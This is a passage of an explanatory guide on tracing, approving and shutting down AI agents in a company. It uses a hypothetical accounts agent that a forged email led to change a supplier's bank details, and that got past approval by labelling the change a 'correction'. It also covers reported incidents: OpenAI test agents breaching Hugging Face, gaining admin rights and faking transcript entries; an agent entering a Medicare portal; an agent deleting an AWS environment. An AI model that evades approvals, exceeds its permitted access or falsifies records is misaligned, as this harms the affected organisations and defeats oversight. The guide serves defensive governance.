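The audit period is a better guide to how long to keep the accounts agent's records. A SOC 2 report may cover how controls worked over a whole year, and if the company kept records for only 180 days, it would have deleted the evidence from the first half by the end of that year. Keeping the short records for 15 months would cover the year plus three months for the audit, and would take up about 180 GB.

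The company doesn't have to keep the full text of emails and prompts that long, for the privacy reasons given earlier. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also calls for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. If a dispute begins, the company should stop deleting records from the sessions involved. Otherwise the forged Brandt email could be deleted on schedule while the auditor was still asking for it.

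## Reconstructing an incident

When Brandt's bookkeeper rings on 23 September, nobody at Marsh's employer knows that an agent was involved. They know only that a payment went to an account the supplier has never heard of. An investigator could proceed in six steps:

1. Copy the logs, transcripts and emails, and suspend automatic deletion.
2. Find the first certain action, meaning one recorded by a system outside the agent's control.
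3. Follow the session and token identifiers from that action in both directions, back to the original request and forward to everything else the session did.
4. Separate the agent's steps from the person's.
5. Establish who authorised each step, and under which rule.
6. Mark every link in the chain as proved, inferred or unknown.

Copying the records comes first because some are soon deleted. Under the 30-day scheme described earlier, the company would keep the full text of the session that changed Brandt's account. But if another clerk's agent read a similar forged email that day and changed nothing, the company would delete the full text of that session on 14 October.

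Switching the agent off can destroy evidence, since its temporary files may be deleted along with the virtual machine it runs on. If the agent is still doing damage, revoking its credentials first is better because it cuts off the agent's access and leaves the files in place. Questioning the agent can wait, because its answers are weak evidence and add new entries to the session under investigation.

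A link is proved if a record that the suspect couldn't have written shows it, or if independent records agree on it. It is inferred if it explains the records best but another explanation remains possible, and unknown if the records fit several explanations about equally well. These labels matter because each inferred link makes the whole chain less certain. If a chain has three inferred links, each 90% likely to be right and independent of the others, the whole chain is only about 73% likely to be right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

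### The Brandt change, investigated twice

In the first scenario, the accounts agent used the shared account `svc-finance`, there was no gateway, and nobody kept the agent's transcripts. The first action the investigator can be certain of is the one the finance system recorded at 10:42:07. The entry has no session identifier, so the investigator has to use its time and content to work out which session it came from.

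The nightly import job uses the same account, but it finished hours earlier and its input file doesn't contain the new account number. A search of the company's mailboxes finds the number in one email to Marsh. The mail server's log shows that the accounts agent opened that email at 10:41. The agent therefore probably made the change, but an employee who had seen the email and knew the shared account's password could also have made it. Marsh says she asked only for the invoice to be settled, and no record confirms or contradicts this.

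The investigator also can't tell which other changes made under `svc-finance` were the agent's, so someone has to call every supplier whose bank details changed under that account since the agent started work.

If the company has the full record, an investigator can follow the reference `7f3a` from the finance system's entry to the gateway's, and from there to session `s-5c19` and Marsh's instruction. Reading forward through the session, they find the email to the payments desk. They can then search all sessions for the false account number, and for other cases in which a blocked change went through seconds later as a "correction".

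| Link | Shared account | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's bank details changed at 10:42:07 | Proved | Proved |
| The accounts agent made the change | Inferred | Proved: three systems' records match |
| It was working for Marsh | Inferred from the mailbox | Proved by the token |
| Marsh asked only for the invoice to be settled | Unknown | Proved: the recorded instruction matches her account |
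| No second employee approved the change | Unknown | Proved by the gateway's record |
| The number came from the forged email | Inferred | Inferred |
| Who forged the email | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the full record can't prove why the agent trusted the email. If the message contained a hidden instruction, the investigator could run the same request many times in a test copy of the finance system, with and without that instruction. If the agent changed the account in 17 of 20 runs with the instruction and 2 of 20 without it, the instruction probably caused the difference. The test would greatly strengthen the inference that the instruction caused the change on 14 September, but wouldn't prove it.

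### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

In July 2026, two companies had to carry out this kind of investigation after a real attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion the company had detected earlier that week. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and concluded that an autonomous agent system was behind them. The company didn't know which model the agents used or whose they were.

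*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on a sandbox it used. The actions ran from 9 to 13 July, though the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July.

OpenAI described its side of the investigation in a technical report in August. The company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer wondering whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and investigators linked it to a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models. At that point they had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

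Investigators made the connection on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its own investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

One matching credential would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places where anyone else could have found them too. Matching credentials, a matching storage account and a matching server name together are much stronger evidence. The companies needed each other's records to establish these matches. Marsh's employer would likewise need Brandt's help if an agent did something in Brandt's customer portal.

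OpenAI took nine days from the start of the compromise to connect it with its own agents, whereas the CISOs in the Trellix survey reported detecting insider incidents in about seven hours. OpenAI had earlier signals. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board they had improvised, and saw some reach the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. Another alert on 5 July showed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service.

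Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

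### Which of the agents did it

Attributing the attack to OpenAI's agents did not identify which ones were responsible. Before the attack, OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same credential for an internal service, much as Marsh's employer did with `svc-finance`. It stopped using that credential for new work in early July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead relied on what the agents wrote. Three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They identified a message's author by finding the transcript in which an agent wrote it. After trying this with 100 randomly chosen messages, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of the agents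 involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, most of the transcripts lacked small parts of the agent's activity, and none included times for individual actions. METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact ones. Just over 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had deliberately created. Those METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden changes.

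OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had at least twice obtained administrator rights on the system that held it, on 13 and 19 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in a way that mattered, but couldn't rule it out. The investigators could have compared the messages with an earlier copy if one had been stored where the agents couldn't reach it.

Both investigations depended on AI to read the records. Hugging Face says its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies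 not to assume their response tools will work on real attack material, so it makes sense to test them beforehand.

One of METR's analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another summarised a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A person should therefore check the original entries behind any link marked as proved.

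### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the organisation whose system the agent entered doesn't appear to have noticed. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Sydney time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the date as 18 June, which is correct in UTC. Investigators should convert every time to UTC before building a timeline, because copying in both dates could make one breach look like two.

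OpenAI searched the records of past training and evaluation runs and had documented the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

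According to OpenAI's email, the agent got in through the public reporting interface without an account or password. The portal's login records couldn't have identified it, so attribution depended on OpenAI's own records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

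OpenAI's email also said that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Services Australia could check this against its own server logs if they were detailed enough. Otherwise, it has to rely on the review by the company whose agent entered the system.

Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He now thinks it is better to give notice "even with partial information". The labels from the sixth step make this easier, because an organisation can use them in its first notice to show which links are proved and which are still unknown. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that later corrections should be dated so readers can see what the organisations knew at each point. OpenAI (2026) did this on 29 July and 26 August, when it added dated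 updates to its first public statement on the Hugging Face attack.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 11–13 July: agents compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems | 18 June (UTC): an agent reached non-public data |
| Detection | Hugging Face detected it in the week of 13 July; OpenAI had an alert about its own systems on 19 July | OpenAI found it by 12 August in a search of old runs |
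| Attribution | 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence | By 12 August, in the same search |
| Notification | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| Records that made attribution possible | Stolen credentials, a storage account and a server name that appeared in both investigations | OpenAI's records of its agents' runs |

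Searching old runs is possible only if someone has kept them, and at OpenAI's scale it is expensive. Shortly before the hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. That is about 14,000 times the 3.6 TB that Marsh's employer would store in 180 days, so an ordinary company could search its records far more cheaply. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about incidents so far.

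The two incidents are weak evidence of how often the accounts agent would do anything similar, because neither happened in an ordinary office deployment. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face in a laboratory test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its coding product cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its level in such hacking tests.

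Much of the evidence also comes from OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions. METR didn't check OpenAI's own report or examine how OpenAI conducted its investigation.

### A disputed outage at AWS

A case from a company's own production systems more closely resembles that of the accounts agent, though the public evidence is much more limited. In December 2025, an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours, mainly affecting China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused the interruption.

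Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that, according to four unnamed people, engineers let Amazon's AI agent Kiro make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One source said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

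Amazon disputes this description. Greenberg (2026) reports that an AWS spokesperson blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. The company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo's *Amazon reportedly pins the blame for AI-caused outage on humans* replies that a person could have made the error, but in this case an agent did.

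The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and could make changes without a second engineer's review, which AWS made mandatory afterwards. If so, the agent could have chosen to delete the environment, and the access controls could also have been too permissive.

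Outsiders can't answer the remaining questions because AWS never published its internal report on the cause, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The most useful record would be that of the agent's session, which should show whether an engineer asked for the deletion, approved it or learned of it afterwards. The permission settings at the time would show whether the engineer had more access than intended, as Amazon's explanation implies.

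### What caused it, and who answers for it

Part of the AWS dispute comes from confusing cause with responsibility. Finding the cause means identifying which component did something and whether the outcome would have been different without it. Whoever is responsible has to explain the outcome, fix it and perhaps pay for it. An agent can be a cause, but it can't pay compensation or lose its job. Amazon's statement that this was "not an AI autonomy issue" confuses the two, because the agent's decision could still have contributed even if the access controls were bad.

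An event usually has several causes in this sense. In the Brandt case, removing any of the first four factors below would probably have kept the money safe:

| Factor | Would the change have failed without it? | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The forged email | Yes | The forger |
| The agent's permission to change suppliers | Yes | Dobbs, who owns the agent, and whoever granted the access |
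| The exemption for corrections in rule SUP-4 | Yes | Whoever wrote and approved the rule |
| The agent's second attempt, as a "correction" | Yes | Dobbs, and perhaps the agent's supplier |
| Marsh's loosely worded request | Perhaps | Marsh, if the company had told her how to instruct the agent |

The full record can establish most of the middle column. The right-hand column also depends on job descriptions, contracts and the law, so a log alone can't fill it in. I think it would be unfair to put most of the blame on Marsh, even though her name is on every entry. She asked for something reasonable and had no control over the agent's permissions or the gateway's rules. Her name shows whose request the agent was working on. If a company treats it as an admission of fault, employees will have a reason to hide their agents.

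In the Medicare case, nobody suggests that an OpenAI employee told the agent to enter the portal, but Kwon apologised for the company and said it should have informed those affected much sooner. Part of OpenAI's responsibility therefore concerns what people did after August, whatever caused the agent's behaviour in June. The government is still considering whether the breach violated Australian law.

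Another question is why the agent behaved as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour came from particular training runs. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for exploiting systems they weren't supposed to use. Marsh's employer couldn't discover a cause like that from its own logs, because the company that trained the model holds the evidence. The employer could require the agent's supplier by contract to investigate serious incidents and share the findings. It can remove the agent's permission to change suppliers before it knows the cause.

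## Deciding whether an agent may go live

After the Brandt payment, Ian Dobbs, who owns the accounts agent, asks the CISO to let it run again. A general question such as "can we see what it does?" won't help the CISO much, because people tend to answer yes. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Illumio, 84% said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes (Help Net Security, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026).

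It is better to ask for a specific control for each concern, and for evidence that it works:

| Concern | Control | Evidence to demand | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown agents | Several independent searches; a named owner for each agent | The agent's inventory entry and the results of the latest searches | Agents inside purchased software, or that ran between searches |
| Unseen actions | A gateway for every tool call, plus the target system's own log | A week of both logs, matched entry by entry | Actions by a route that leaves no trace in either log |
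| Agent or person unclear | A login for the agent that no person can use | Log entries for the same action by Marsh and by the agent | Agents that work in an employee's open browser session |
| Authority unclear | A delegation token with narrow permissions | A decoded token, the matching log entry and a refused request | Whether the employee wanted that particular action |
| Record unreliable | A second copy of the log under another administrator | A test in which someone alters an entry and the comparison exposes it | Actions that never reached a log; administrators who collude |

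All this evidence comes from running systems, because a written policy proves little. In a survey by Delinea, an identity-security company, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on which data AI tools may access. But only about 51% of organisations checked access against policy in real time, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, similarly argues that a policy of minimal permissions doesn't show which permissions an agent had when something went wrong.

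### Grading agents by what they can do

Few companies could demand all of this for every agent, and an agent that summarises public documents doesn't need it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Three grades are enough to start with, and each adds controls to the one before:

| Grade | Examples | Controls to have first |
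|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search mail, look up an invoice | Named owner, own login, a short list of systems it may read |
| Reversible changes | Reclassify an invoice, update a draft | Gateway, a log with old and new values, a tested way to undo changes |
| Irreversible or costly changes | Pay a supplier, change bank details, delete records | Approval by a person beforehand, a protected log, a tested way to stop the agent |

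The grade should depend on the consequence of an action, so some read-only agents belong in the top grade. The agent that entered the Medicare portal caused a breach just by reading data. A change also counts as reversible only if somebody would notice it in time. Anyone at Marsh's employer could have restored Brandt's old account number in seconds, but nobody knew the new one was wrong for nine days, and by then the money was gone.

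The accounts agent belongs in the top grade because of one tool, `update_supplier`. Without it, the agent could only search mail, look up invoices and email the payments desk. That would put it in the middle grade, provided it could email nobody else and the desk sent money only to accounts already on file.

Grading tools one by one can miss dangerous combinations. If the agent may read the payroll file and email the payments desk, it can disclose everyone's salary in two permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the related point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The email, for example, looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that its contents came from the payroll file.

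*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to turn grades into gateway rules. The gateway first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Categories that are too coarse block safe work, but very fine ones are hard to maintain.

Categories can also fail when the agent chooses which one applies. Rule SUP-4 exempted corrections from approval, and the agent got its change through by calling it a correction. The Australian Signals Directorate wants system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. The gateway should therefore check which field is changing and ignore the agent's description of the change.

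Illumio's respondents seem to neglect such lists. When asked for their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top, although they depend on the AI following its instructions.

### A trace test before launch

A company can test its records before launch. A tester has the agent perform 60 actions and writes down what happened. For each action, an analyst then uses only the logs to identify the agent, the person it worked for, the authority it had and the result. An action counts as traced only if all four answers are right.

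The analyst shouldn't know what the tester did. The tester should also mix in some changes that people make by hand, because otherwise the analyst could answer "the accounts agent, for Marsh" every time. Those changes should be scored separately. Some of the 60 should be attempts that the gateway blocks, and some should go through a sub-agent.

Suppose the analyst traces all 60. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a perfect result in n independent attempts is

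(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A failure rate of 5% or more would therefore produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%. To lower the limit to 1%, the analyst would have to trace 300 actions without a mistake, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. One failure in 60 raises the limit from about 5% to nearly 8%.

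For an agent that makes 500 calls a day, a 5% failure rate would mean 25 untraceable calls a day, and a 1% rate would mean five. If each trace takes ten minutes, a test of 60 traces takes ten hours and a test of 300 takes 50 hours. The 60-trace test seems reasonable for an agent that makes reversible changes, and the 300-trace test for an agent that can redirect payments.

The limit applies only to the mix of actions in the test. If the tester divides the 60 actions equally among three tools, each tool gets only 20, and the failure rate for any one of them could still be almost 14%. An agent whose risk comes mostly from `update_supplier` needs most of its test actions to use that tool.

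Running more trials does not reveal what an agent will do in situations nobody thought to test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies them permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped the attempt, which someone testing a report-writing agent would have been unlikely to anticipate.

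The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. The trace test measures the company's records, so an agent could pass with 300 out of 300 and then take a harmful action that is fully traceable.

The company can close some of this gap by giving a tester a day to try to change a supplier record through the agent without leaving an entry in the gateway's log. After launch, it should keep comparing that log with the finance system's, and repeat the trace test when the agent gets a new model, tool or permission.

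### Human approval and its limits

Requiring a person to approve every risky action does not fully solve the problem of unforeseen behaviour, because approvers often miss dangerous requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

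Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The people caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers weren't risking projects of their own. An accounts clerk asked to approve a real payment might be more careful. But in real use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of individual requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because a plan gives them something to judge, or simply because they prefer another approach. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

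Other evidence suggests that frequent approval requests wear people down. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore count approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the software to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, such as one that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

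Suppose the accounts agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and requests approval three times per task. At 30 seconds per request, careful review would take 25 hours a day. If the agent requested approval only for changes to bank details, there would be about two requests per working day, based on the 42 changes the finance system logged in September. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft made a similar argument to NIST, proposing that only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a person.

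*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends an approver who has the expertise to judge the agent's work and nothing to gain from approving it, and suggests rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. Marsh wants to be done with the invoice, so she would be a poor choice even if the company did not require a second employee to approve it. The approver should see the email that the new account number came from and call Brandt on a number already on file, in case the email is forged.

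A company can use Anthropic's method to test its own approvers by planting one false change of bank details a week that has no effect if approved. If the approvers catch all 50 in a year, their true miss rate is probably below 6%.

The CISO also needs to know who controls the approval settings. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before changing their default. If the decision to launch an agent relies on a supplier's approval prompts, the CISO should specify the setting and make sure that employees can't change it.

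### Stopping an agent

If an agent does go wrong, switching it off takes several steps. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of the usual ones proves that the work has stopped. The table applies their analysis to the accounts agent and adds a row for disabling its identity:

| Step | What it achieves | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
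| Disable the identity | The agent can't log in again | Tokens it already has may work until they expire |
| Cancel the tokens | The issuer stops accepting those tokens | A sub-agent uses its own token, or a system completes a request it has already accepted |
| Stop the process | That program ends | Queued jobs, scheduled tasks and remote sub-agents continue |
| Tell sub-agents to cancel | They receive the request | Work they have passed on continues |
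| Block the agent's authority at the finance system | The system refuses later changes made under it | Changes saved before the block remain |

The block at the finance system is the most dependable step, because a late request has to arrive there to do harm. Zhu and Wang tested this in a simulation without real outside services. An already scheduled change still went through when they only cancelled the task, or when they withdrew the authority without a block at the receiving system. The receiving system rejected the change when they withdrew the authority and also blocked it there.

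The verdict can be stopped, still running or indeterminate. If a sub-agent's server doesn't answer, the verdict is indeterminate, however long the company waits. If the company took silence to mean the sub-agent had stopped, it might restore Brandt's account number, and a queued job could overwrite it an hour later.

Stopping everything can also cause harm. If the supplier-records sub-agent also works for the purchasing department, the company should withdraw only the authority it received from the accounts agent. *VERA* (2026) requires revocation to work this way in systems where an agent can have several sources of authority. But the sub-agent must not use the purchasing department's permission to finish the accounts agent's work.

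When a company revokes an agent's authority, it may also have to tell outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that, at common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can still be bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation. If the agent negotiates payment dates with suppliers, the company needs to notify them as soon as the agent loses that authority.

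Many companies are slow to revoke an agent's access. In Okta's survey, 26% said they could do it within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent at all. The remaining companies, which may take days, make up about 40% if the 55% includes the 26%, and 14% if it doesn't. Even a few hours is too slow for an agent that can move money, since one that makes 500 calls in an eight-hour day makes almost 190 in three hours.

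All of the companies that rated their own governance as advanced could stop a rogue agent, and half could revoke access within minutes. Among those that called themselves reactive, 18% couldn't stop a rogue agent. This is weaker evidence for investing in governance than it looks, because Okta defined "advanced" as having automated, real-time access controls, which almost includes quick revocation by definition.

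These figures concern access, but an agent may keep running after it loses access. Help Net Security reports that some organisations in Delinea's survey can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the session. Somebody also has to decide to act. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance. When an agent stepped outside its job, 11% blocked it automatically, 38% waited for a person's approval and 24% only logged it.

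Goli wants companies to test the whole shutdown procedure, including cancelling queued actions. For the accounts agent, a tester could start a sub-agent, schedule a harmless supplier change for five minutes later and then order the shutdown. The tester would record the time from the order to the last action that any system accepted.

### Waiting or launching narrowly

Security specialists disagree about whether all these controls must exist before an agent starts work. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, argues for waiting. He told Help Net Security that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. Companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". In Illumio's survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting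 up the right safeguards. Nandakumara would keep any agent without a named owner out of production.

Michael Scott, the CISO of the data-security company Immuta, says that agents there must pass a review before anyone can publish them, and again before they get new integrations (Help Net Security, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, 2026). He treats an agent as less trustworthy than the employee it works for, because the agent may do a task in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions.

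The case for a narrow launch is that a company learns from real work what it can't learn in a test. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber security, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. Its joint guidance from May recommends expanding or reducing an agent's access based on continuous evaluation. The same guidance says gaps in today's evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible", so a company that waits for proof of safety could wait for years.

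Waiting doesn't necessarily keep agents out. In Delinea's survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Even Nandakumara says that teams already running agents can start adding controls before they have a complete inventory.

Both sides would keep an untested agent away from supplier payments. They mainly disagree about whether an agent launched with a narrow scope will keep to it. The joint guidance itself gives a reason for doubt. In its hypothetical procurement case, the company checked the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents gradually came to rely on the agent.

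A few facts about the particular agent should determine whether it goes live. The most important are the worst thing it could do before anyone noticed and whether the company could undo it. Next is whether something outside the agent, such as a gateway or the finance system, enforces the narrow limits. A launch isn't narrow if its limits exist only in the agent's instructions. The company also needs to know whether it can stop the agent faster than the damage would grow, and what employees will use in the meantime if it says no.

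The decision also depends on whose systems the agent touches. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Marsh's employer can block the agent at its own finance system in minutes. It depends on Brandt to block the agent in Brandt's customer portal, so it needs an agreement with Brandt before the launch.

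Suppose, using invented figures, that the accounts agent saves $2,000 a week, of which supplier updates contribute $200, and that one false bank account costs $50,000. Keeping the whole agent off for eight weeks costs $16,000, which is worthwhile only if the chance of such a loss in that time is above 32%. Removing only the supplier-update tool costs $200 a week, which is worthwhile if the weekly chance of a loss is above 0.4%. When the most dangerous tool provides a small part of the benefit, removing that tool is likely to be justified at a much lower risk than keeping the whole agent off.

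On these facts, the accounts agent can go back to work without `update_supplier` once it has its own login, the gateway enforces that restriction, and it has passed the 60-action test. To keep the launch narrow, the approval should expire after, say, 60 days unless Dobbs and the CISO both renew it. Nandakumara's division of responsibility fits this case, with the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome and the CISO responsible for the agent's access and how quickly someone can stop it.

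The agent should get the tool back only after the company has removed the exemption from SUP-4, arranged for a second employee to approve each change, and passed both the 300-action test and the shutdown test. If the company can't do all of this, clerks can keep entering the two or so changes a day by hand.
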